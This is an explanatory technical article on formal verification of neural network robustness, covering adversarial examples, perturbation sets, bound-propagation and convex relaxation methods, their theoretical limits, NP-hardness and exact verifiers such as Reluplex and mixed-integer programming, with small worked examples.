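# Formal verification of neural network robustness, and which robustness guarantees are achievable

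## What a robustness guarantee states

Formal verification of neural network robustness means proving that no input in a stated set can make a neural network behave incorrectly. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs engineers try, so a network that passes every test gives them evidence but no proof. The field developed around image classifiers, after researchers reported in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it. It has since spread to networks that advise aircraft, control machines and process text.

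A classifier takes an input, such as a picture written as a list of pixel values, and computes one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. In a neural network the scores come out of a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, with weights fixed during training, and passes that sum through a simple nonlinear function. Much of the verification literature assumes one particular function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

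$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

A ReLU unit is either active, when it outputs its sum unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. The network is difficult to analyse because units can switch between the two. As long as none does, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse.

### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered by an imperceptible, deliberately computed change that flips a network's prediction. The same altered images often fooled other networks, including networks with a different number of layers or a different training set, so a quirk of one training run could not be the whole explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), attributed adversarial examples to how close to linear these networks are. A linear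 score over thousands of pixels can change a lot while each pixel barely changes, provided that all the small changes push the score in the same direction.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that classified a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, the network classified the picture as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0078 is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

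### The perturbation set

A robustness guarantee must specify exactly which changed inputs it covers. These inputs form the perturbation set, usually all inputs within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a given one, so the guarantee's coverage depends on how distance is measured.

The maximum norm measures the largest change to any single value. Digital images store each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the maximum norm, every colour value of every pixel may therefore rise or fall by up to 8 steps on the original scale, all at once and independently of each other.

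The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a Euclidean limit applies to all the changes combined. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 steps to one of those numbers, or about 2.3 steps to all of them together. The maximum-norm set at 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 steps to every number at once, but excludes the 127-step change to one number. Neither set contains the other, so a guarantee for one does not automatically hold for the other.

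Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used these two values for CIFAR-10 in *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They took the values from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the set. They also acknowledge that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because the leaderboard's attacks then alter images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. The guarantee is still useful, since a detector that catches today's attacks may miss other changes in the set. But the objection shows that $\varepsilon$ is a convention, and a proof at 8/255 does not cover a change of 9/255 or a rotation of a few degrees.

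### Verification as a minimisation

Write $f_j(x)$ for the score that the network gives class $j$ on input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

The decision is correct while the margin is positive. If $C$ is the perturbation set around an input, the robustness specification (the formal statement of what the network must do on every input in the set) is

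$$\min_{x' \in C} m(x') > 0.$$

So the verifier has to minimise the margin over the set, or at least show that the minimum is above zero. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses an equivalent form, with a separate minimum for the gap between the correct class and each other class. Some definitions require only that the label stay the same across the set. A network that gives every image the same label meets that condition, which is a good reason to define the margin by the correct class.

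Testing every allowed input is infeasible. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 8 steps up or down, each has up to 17 settings. That gives up to $17^{3072}$ possible images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

A much smaller network shows what a proof looks like. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

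The constant 2.5 can be read as the fixed score of the correct class, and $h_1 + h_2$ as the score of the only other class. The perturbation set is the square of all points within maximum-norm distance 1 of the origin, and the margin at the origin is 2.5. The hidden units come from the running example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026), though the inputs in that example run from 0 to 1.

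To find the smallest margin, find the largest value of $h_1 + h_2$. For any two numbers, $\max(0,a) + \max(0,b)$ equals the largest of $0$, $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Putting in $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$ gives

$$h_1 + h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2,\; 2x_1).$$

On the square, none of these four expressions exceeds 2, so the margin is at least $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$. The margin equals 0.5 along the whole edge $x_1 = 1$, including the point $(1, 0)$, where both hidden units equal 1. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, which is positive, so the network is robust on the square.

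That shortcut depends on having two hidden units. For real networks, verifiers either compute quick bounds on the units or split the problem into cases. This example is small enough to show how much precision each approach loses and how much computation it takes.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which is an input in the set for which the network violates the property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly stricter definition of soundness that also requires every counterexample the verifier produces to be genuine.

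A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound, so the usefulness of a sound but incomplete verifier depends on how often it gives a definite answer. Such a verifier typically computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum margin. For the example network, where the true minimum is 0.5, a lower bound of 0.2 would prove robustness. A lower bound of −1 would also be correct but would settle nothing. Some of these methods report a suspected counterexample when the bound is too weak, and Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, note that it may be a false alarm. Running the network on the suspect input shows whether the counterexample is real.

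A complete verifier is guaranteed to resolve every question only if it has unlimited time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete verifier and resolves only some of them. Users can still get more answers by waiting longer, whereas a fixed bounding method returns the same weak bound however long they wait.

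Both words describe the algorithm on paper. *SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that an implementation of a sound method may contain bugs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the proof concerns an idealised full-precision network, while the deployed copy may compute slightly different numbers.

### Attacks give an upper bound, proofs a lower one

Researchers want to know a network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute it exactly for large networks, so researchers bound it from above and below.

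An attack searches for an input with a negative margin. If it finds one, the network is not robust at that test input. Otherwise, the network may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which every attack tried fails, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A sound proof exists only where the network is robust, so certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a proof covering the whole perturbation set, is a lower bound.

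Even in the two-input example, a search can miss failing inputs. If the constant is 1.99 instead of 2.5, the margin along the edge $x_1 = 1$ drops to −0.01 and the network is no longer robust, but the failing inputs fill only about 0.25% of the square. A hundred random test points miss all of them about 78% of the time. An attack that follows the slope of the margin downhill reaches the failing edge from most starting points. But in a quarter of the square, both hidden units are inactive and the margin is flat, so an attack that starts there never moves.

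Researchers have overestimated the robustness of larger networks in the same way. Kohli and colleagues recall that many models looked robust against weak attacks and then scored essentially 0% against stronger ones. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every entry to try to prevent this. According to Bunzel (2026), *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on that leaderboard at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly (its standard accuracy) and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy on that test set is thus at most 75.28%, and a better attack could lower this upper bound.

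Croce and colleagues left certificates off their leaderboard because the lower bounds often badly understate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification. De Palma reports that networks trained to withstand attacks do withstand them, but that verifiers cannot certify these networks in reasonable time. For such a network, the gap between the certified lower bound and the upper bound from attacks can be wide, and it reflects both the network's real weakness and the verifier's limits.

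### One input or a whole region

The guarantees described so far concern local robustness, meaning that each covers only the area around one input. Certified accuracy counts these guarantees over a test set, so it proves nothing about a new image. An operator can run the verifier on that image to learn whether its predicted label is stable nearby, but not whether the label is right, because the correct class is unknown.

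A specification can also cover a whole region of inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified specifications of this kind for ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft made of 45 small networks. Each network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right", and the system gives the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The verifier proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other 4. Writing such a specification requires knowing the right output throughout the region, which is feasible for aircraft geometry and very hard for photographs.

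The term "global robustness" usually refers to a property of all pairs of nearby inputs. Fukuda and colleagues require that whenever two inputs in the region differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a chosen output differs by at most $\delta$. That suits a cruise controller, whose commands should not jump when traffic barely changes. Requiring the same label on every close pair is too strict for classifiers. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) observe in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between labels, and points next to the boundary have close neighbours on the other side. They let the network abstain near boundaries. Athavale and colleagues instead require agreement only when the network is highly confident on both inputs. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition, so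 readers need the formula to interpret a claim of global robustness.

Global claims are also harder to prove, because the verifier has to track two runs of the network at once. Athavale and colleagues report that local tools can handle networks with thousands of units, while the best earlier verifier of their confidence-based property could handle only 15 ReLU units. Their own tool handles networks with up to 500. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) notes that a property over all possible inputs also covers meaningless noise that no camera would record.

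### Systems that act, and three separate questions

A policy is a rule, often a network, that picks an action, possibly at random, from what the system observes. The ACAS Xu networks are examples. The true reward is the quantity designers want to be high, such as safe flight with few needless turns. They usually cannot write it down, so they train the system to maximise a measurable substitute, the proxy reward. Kohli and colleagues list the difficulty of stating correct behaviour precisely among the open problems of verification. This difficulty matters more for policies than for image classifiers, where a human label settles what counts as an error. A proof that a policy meets a specification is useful only to the extent that the specification captures what the designers want, and maximising the proxy reward may lead the system to situations where the two rewards differ.

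For both classifiers and policies, three questions need separate answers: whether a robust system exists for the task, whether training can learn one from data, and whether anyone can prove that the result is robust. All three arise in Leino and colleagues' work on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. They proved that if a classifier's local Lipschitz constants are small enough to certify a given finite set of points, then some classifier exists whose global constant certifies the same points. They added that training may not find such a network, and that even if it does, the computed estimate of the constant may be too loose to certify points that the true constant would certify. Proving that one accurate network is robust shows that a robust network exists for its task and perturbation set, but an existence proof does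 not provide a way to train or verify the network.

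## Bounding a network's outputs without search

Verifiers can compute a lower bound on the margin relatively quickly by using a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every combination of values the network's units can take. If the margin is positive throughout the relaxation, it is positive for every allowed input. If the margin is negative somewhere in the relaxation, the network may still be robust, because there may be no allowed input that produces those values. Tighter relaxations give fewer of these inconclusive results but take more computation.

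### Interval bound propagation

The simplest relaxation gives each unit its own interval. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre and a radius. Suppose a layer computes $z = Wx + b$ and its inputs have centres $c$ and radii $r$. The outputs then have

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

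where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $W$. The absolute values are there because a weight of −3 can move the sum as far as a weight of 3 can. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps an interval $[l, u]$ to $[\mathrm{ReLU}(l), \mathrm{ReLU}(u)]$. Repeating these two steps through all the layers costs about as much as running the network twice. De Palma calls this the least expensive incomplete verifier.

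In the two-input example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The sums $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ both have centre 0 and radius 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in $[0, 2]$. The last layer computes $m = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$, which has centre 0.5 and radius 2, so the bound is $m \geq -1.5$. The true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

Both hidden intervals are exact, with $h_1$ reaching 2 at the corner $(1, 1)$ and $h_2$ reaching 2 at $(1, -1)$. But no allowed input makes both equal 2, since that would require $x_1 = 2$. The error comes from treating $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent when they depend on the same inputs. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, show the same error in $x - x$, which is always 0, but for $x$ in $[0, 1]$ interval arithmetic gives $[-1, 1]$.

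Gowal and colleagues remove one instance of this error. A verifier that bounds each class's score and then subtracts treats every hidden unit that feeds both scores as two independent quantities. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last linear layer, so that the two weights on each hidden unit are combined before bounding. This doesn't tighten the bound in the example, because the correct class's score is constant there.

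### Linear bound propagation

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which bounds each unit by straight lines instead of constants. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) works in much the same way.

Suppose the verifier already knows that a unit's sum $z$ lies in $[l, u]$. If $l \geq 0$ the ReLU outputs $z$, and if $u \leq 0$ it outputs 0, so neither case needs a relaxation. If $l < 0 < u$ the unit is undecided, and

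$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over $[l, u]$, and the graph lies below it because ReLU is convex. The lower line passes through the origin and stays below the graph for any slope between 0 and 1.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden units plus a constant. It replaces each unit that has a positive weight by its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight by its upper line. This leaves a linear function of that layer's sums, and those sums are linear functions of the layer before. Continuing to the input gives a guarantee of the form $m(x) \geq a \cdot x + b$ for every $x$ in the perturbation set. If that set contains everything within maximum-norm distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, the smallest value of the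 right-hand side is

$$a \cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

For a Euclidean set, the length of the vector $a$ takes the place of the sum.

In the example both sums lie in $[-2, 2]$, so the upper line is $z/2 + 1$. The margin subtracts both hidden units, so both take their upper lines:

$$m \;\geq\; 2.5 - \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5 - \tfrac{z_1 + z_2}{2} = 0.5 - x_1 \;\geq\; -0.5.$$

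This bound is better than −1.5 because $x_2$ cancels, which is possible only while both units are still written in terms of the same inputs. The proof still fails because the upper lines are too high. At $(1, 0)$, each hidden unit equals 1, but its upper line equals 1.5.

The verifier needs $l$ and $u$ before it can draw the lines. To get them, CROWN runs the same backward substitution for every hidden unit, from the first layer to the last, treating each unit in turn as the output. A loose interval in an early layer loosens the intervals in later layers. For a network with more than 10,000 units, Zhang and colleagues report computing a certified bound in about one minute on one processor core. They also derive suitable lines for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Transformers, the networks behind language models, need further bounds for operations such as softmax.

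### Better slopes and costlier relaxations

Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. For each undecided ReLU, CROWN gives the lower line slope 1 if $u$ is larger than $|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise. This increased the certified radius, the largest $\varepsilon$ with a proof of robustness, by up to 26% over Fast-Lin.

The lower slope has no effect in the example, because the margin uses only the upper lines. If the margin were $0.5 + h_1 + h_2$ instead, only the lower lines would count. With slope $\alpha$ for both units,

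$$0.5 + \alpha z_1 + \alpha z_2 = 0.5 + 2\alpha x_1 \;\geq\; 0.5 - 2\alpha.$$

Slope 1 gives a bound of −1.5, and slope 0 gives 0.5, which is exact. In a deeper network, the best slope for a unit depends on the layers after it, so a rule based only on $l$ and $u$ will often give a poor slope.

α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time and the result is still sound. The α,β-CROWN team, whose verifier won the 2026 competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, optimises the bounds on hidden layers together with the final bound. Each gradient step costs roughly another round of bound propagation,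 which runs well on graphics processors.

Linear programming is slower than CROWN, but its bounds are at least as tight. For each undecided unit, it imposes the constraints $h \geq 0$, $h \geq z$ and $h \leq u(z-l)/(u-l)$, which enclose a triangle. A solver then finds the smallest margin that satisfies the constraints of all units together. The region between any pair of CROWN lines contains the whole triangle, so for the same $l$ and $u$ no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program. In the example, the linear program also gives −0.5, because it permits $h_1 = h_2 = 1.5$ at $(1, 0)$.

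A semidefinite relaxation is tighter on this example. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied the idea to ReLU networks in 2018. They started from an exact description of a ReLU in quadratic terms: $h \geq 0$, $h \geq z$ and $h^2 = hz$. The relaxation introduces a variable for each product of two units and requires the matrix of products to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any linear combination of units must come out non-negative. In the example, adding the equations for the two hidden units and completing the squares gives

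$$(h_1 + h_2 - x_1)^2 + (h_1 - h_2 - x_2)^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 \leq 2.$$

So $h_1 + h_2 \leq x_1 + \sqrt{2} \leq 1 + \sqrt{2}$, and the margin is at least $1.5 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.086. This proves robustness without splitting into cases. But a network with 10,000 units requires a matrix of about 100 million entries, while CROWN requires only two lines per unit.

### The single-neuron barrier

By 2019 many methods used lines and triangles, and it was unclear how much they could still improve. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, computed the best bound that any such method could reach. They solved two linear programs for every hidden unit to get the tightest $l$ and $u$ that triangles allow, then one more for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

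They compared this optimum with a fast linear method, an attack and a complete verifier limited to one hour. The table shows their results, converted from error rates to accuracies, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The first three result columns show certified accuracy, and the last shows empirical robust accuracy.

| How the network was trained | $\varepsilon$ | Fast linear bound | Best triangle bound | Complete verifier | Attack |
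|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| On linear bounds | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the complete verifier proved 65.63% of the test images robust and the best triangle bound proved 38.41%. At least 27% of the images are therefore robust, but no triangle method can prove it. The true figure may be higher, because the complete verifier ran out of time on many of the remaining images. This gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. For the network trained on linear bounds, the complete verifier finished, and the triangle bound falls only 2.8 percentage points short of the exact answer.

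Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest successful perturbation an attack found. On MNIST, that perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on linear bounds. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset, and part of each gap may exist because the attack missed a smaller perturbation. They also proved that a second family of methods, which bounds the margin through the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, has the same ceiling.

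The ceiling applies when a relaxation treats each ReLU as a function of a single number, its sum $z$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by bounding each unit in terms of all the separate inputs to that sum, while still handling one unit at a time. In the two-input example, $x_1 \leq 1$ implies $h_1 \leq 1 + x_2$ and $h_2 \leq 1 - x_2$. Adding these gives $h_1 + h_2 \leq 2$, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the exact bound. On a set of benchmark networks, a fast algorithm built on such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible triangle method.

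### What intervals can prove in principle

Training can change how tight a bound is. Two theorems about intervals appear to conflict on how tight the bound could become with ideal weights.

Baader and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, some ReLU network approximates $f$ so that interval propagation gives the minimum and maximum of $f$ to within $\delta$ on every box of inputs in the region. Networks that compute the same function can have different interval bounds, depending on their weights. In one of their examples, two networks exactly encode a function that falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Interval propagation over $[0, 1]$ gives $[0, 1.5]$ for one network and the exact range, $[0, 1]$, for the other.

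Their proof cuts the range of $f$ into thin slices and builds each slice out of small bumps placed on a grid. Each slice's output stays within the height of the slice, and only four slices can add to the interval error for any box. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the network would be too large to build for images. They do not determine how large such a network has to be or whether ordinary training could find one.

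Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. They showed that interval propagation cannot prove robustness at all of those radii for any ReLU network. A classifier that is robust at all of them must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it equals 0 at both −1 and 1. They also proved that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, interval propagation over some smaller box strictly between them gives an interval containing that value. Some box inside $(-1, 1)$ therefore gets an interval containing 0, so interval propagation cannot prove that the output is positive on that box.

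The function $1 - |x|$ shows how the two theorems are consistent. It classifies the three points robustly at every radius below 1. When it is written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, its interval lower bound on $[-r, r]$ is $1 - 2r$, so intervals prove robustness at 0 only for radii below 0.5. By the 2019 theorem, another network approximates the same function with interval error at most $\delta$, and intervals prove that network robust at all three points for every radius below $1 - \delta$. So for each radius below 1, there is a network that intervals can prove robust, but no single network can be proved robust this way at every such radius.

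Mirman and colleagues seem to claim too much when they present their three-point theorem as an explanation for why certified accuracy lags so far behind standard accuracy. Benchmarks fix $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the theorem does not rule out a network that intervals can prove robust as long as $\varepsilon$ is less than half the distance between differently labelled images. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive because it holds at a fixed radius. For points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, intervals cannot prove any such network robust at radius $\alpha$ on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more points. At a radius of 0.5 that is nine points, although a network with one hidden layer can be robust on any number of them. A second hidden layer removes this limit, since earlier work they cite shows that two are enough for tight interval approximation.

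Researchers still use intervals to train networks for verification. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the state-of-the-art methods all rely on intervals, even though tighter relaxations are available.

### Relaxing several units together

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that even the triangle relaxation, the most precise single-neuron relaxation, cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes certain simple functions of several inputs, such as the maximum of two numbers. This is consistent with the 2019 theorem, which guarantees bounds only to within $\delta$.

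Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, ask whether relaxing several units jointly removes the barrier. They write the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with both inputs in $[0, 1]$. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Bounding the ReLU in terms of both $x_2$ and its input, $x_1 - x_2$, gives the exact upper bound of 1.

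For general networks, though, they proved that joint relaxation is incomplete. They considered the tightest convex relaxation of each whole layer, which is more than any practical verifier computes. In their counterexample, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a set that contains the points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ but not their midpoint $(1, 1)$. Any convex set containing both points must also contain the midpoint. The later layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 for every input in the square but 0 at the midpoint. The relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0 when the true minimum is 1. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

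Relaxing several layers together does not help in general either. Mao and colleagues let one relaxation cover any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them. They then insert layers that copy their input until the two critical parts of the network are too far apart for one relaxation to cover both. The error can again be arbitrarily large, and the result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. They checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically.

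These are worst cases, and joint constraints can still help a great deal on a particular network. In the two-input example, adding the single constraint $h_1 + h_2 \leq 2$ raises the linear program's bound from −0.5 to the exact value, 0.5. A constraint like this, which holds for every real input but excludes some points the triangles allow, is called a cutting plane. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds with two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

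Mao and colleagues also give two ways to make joint relaxation exact. The first is to rewrite the network. For every ReLU network and every convex input region with flat faces, there is an equivalent network for which relaxing whole layers gives exact bounds. Their construction clips the output to its true range, so it requires already knowing the bounds that verification is supposed to compute. The second is to split the inputs into regions on which each layer's set of possible values is convex. With whole-layer relaxations, the worst-case number of regions is never higher than with single-neuron relaxations, and for some networks it is exponentially lower.

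## Exact verification by splitting into cases

A relaxation loses precision at undecided ReLUs, which may be active or inactive depending on the input. A verifier can avoid this loss by treating the two states as separate cases. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the margin is a linear function of the input, and linear constraints define the region of inputs that fit those choices. Linear programming then finds the exact smallest margin in that region, and the lowest result over all cases is the true minimum.

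Splitting takes up to $2^k$ cases for $k$ undecided units, so the two-unit example has four cases and a network with 300 undecided units could have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Practical verifiers therefore try to prove many cases at once.

### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues gave a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the solution is a counterexample, which a computer can check by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

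The proof translates logical formulas into networks. It starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU computes this clause:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c)) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b).$$

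The result is 0 if $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 1 for the other seven assignments. The results for $n$ clauses add up to $n$ exactly when every clause is true.

But a network also accepts fractions, and setting every variable to ½ would satisfy every clause. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to keep each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these units let through every value between 0 and 1. They repaired the proof with two ReLUs per variable that compute $|x_i - ½|$, which reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. Their version with a single hidden layer can be rearranged into a margin:

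$$m(x) = \sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|\right) + \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_j(x)),$$

where $s_j$ adds up the three terms of clause $j$. Let the perturbation set be all points within maximum-norm distance ½ of $(½, \ldots, ½)$, so that each input runs from 0 to 1. Neither sum can be negative there, and the margin is zero only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula has no solution.

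Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. The original proof relied on guessing a counterexample, but didn't show that the number of digits needed to write it down is polynomial in the size of the input. They instead guess which ReLU units are active, then use linear programming to check whether a counterexample exists for that choice. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit.

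A counterexample is a short proof that a network is not robust, but a proof of robustness can be much longer. Most researchers doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability. If they are right, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any format.

The theorem rules out a complete verifier that is fast on every network, assuming NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is still hard for networks with one hidden layer and, separately, for networks whose weights take only three values. But the theorem does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The number of undecided units limits the number of cases, and on a small perturbation set most units of a trained network may never switch.

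### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a current value and repeatedly corrects values that lie outside their bounds. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its sum and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the sum. It corrects a mismatch by changing one of the two variables, which may push others out of bounds and require further corrections. It splits on a unit only after correcting it five times.

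The worked example for Reluplex is a network with one input between 0 and 1 and two hidden units. The network's output equals its input, and Reluplex checks whether that output can be at least 0.5. It sets the output to 0.5, raises one hidden unit's output to match, raises that unit's weighted sum, and then sets the input to 0.5. The other hidden unit's sum no longer matches the input, so Reluplex changes it to −0.5. All the values are now consistent, and the search ends without a split.

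The collision-avoidance networks were much harder to verify. For the "clear of conflict" property described earlier, the 41 successful proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units, but the deepest chain of nested splits averaged only 47. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

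Reluplex also traces contradictions back to the splits that caused them. If the fifth of eight splits made the bounds on a variable contradict each other, Reluplex can undo the last three splits at once. A newer verifier, NeuralSAT, also learns a logical clause from each contradiction so that it can avoid repeating the combination of splits that caused it (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

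### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU with output $h$ has a sum $z$ between $l$ and $u$, where $l < 0 < u$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* encodes it with one variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq z, \qquad h \leq u\,a, \qquad h \leq z - l(1 - a).$$

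If $a = 1$, the last constraint becomes $h \leq z$, so $h = z$ and the unit is active. If $a = 0$, the third becomes $h \leq 0$, so $h = 0$ and the unit is inactive. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on $h$ and $z$ reduce to the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver starts from that relaxation and splits on the variables $a$ as needed.

Loose values of $l$ and $u$ leave the encoding exact but slow down the search. In the two-input example, the starting bound on the margin is −0.5 with the correct range $[-2, 2]$ for both sums, and −998.5 with the range $[-1000, 1000]$.

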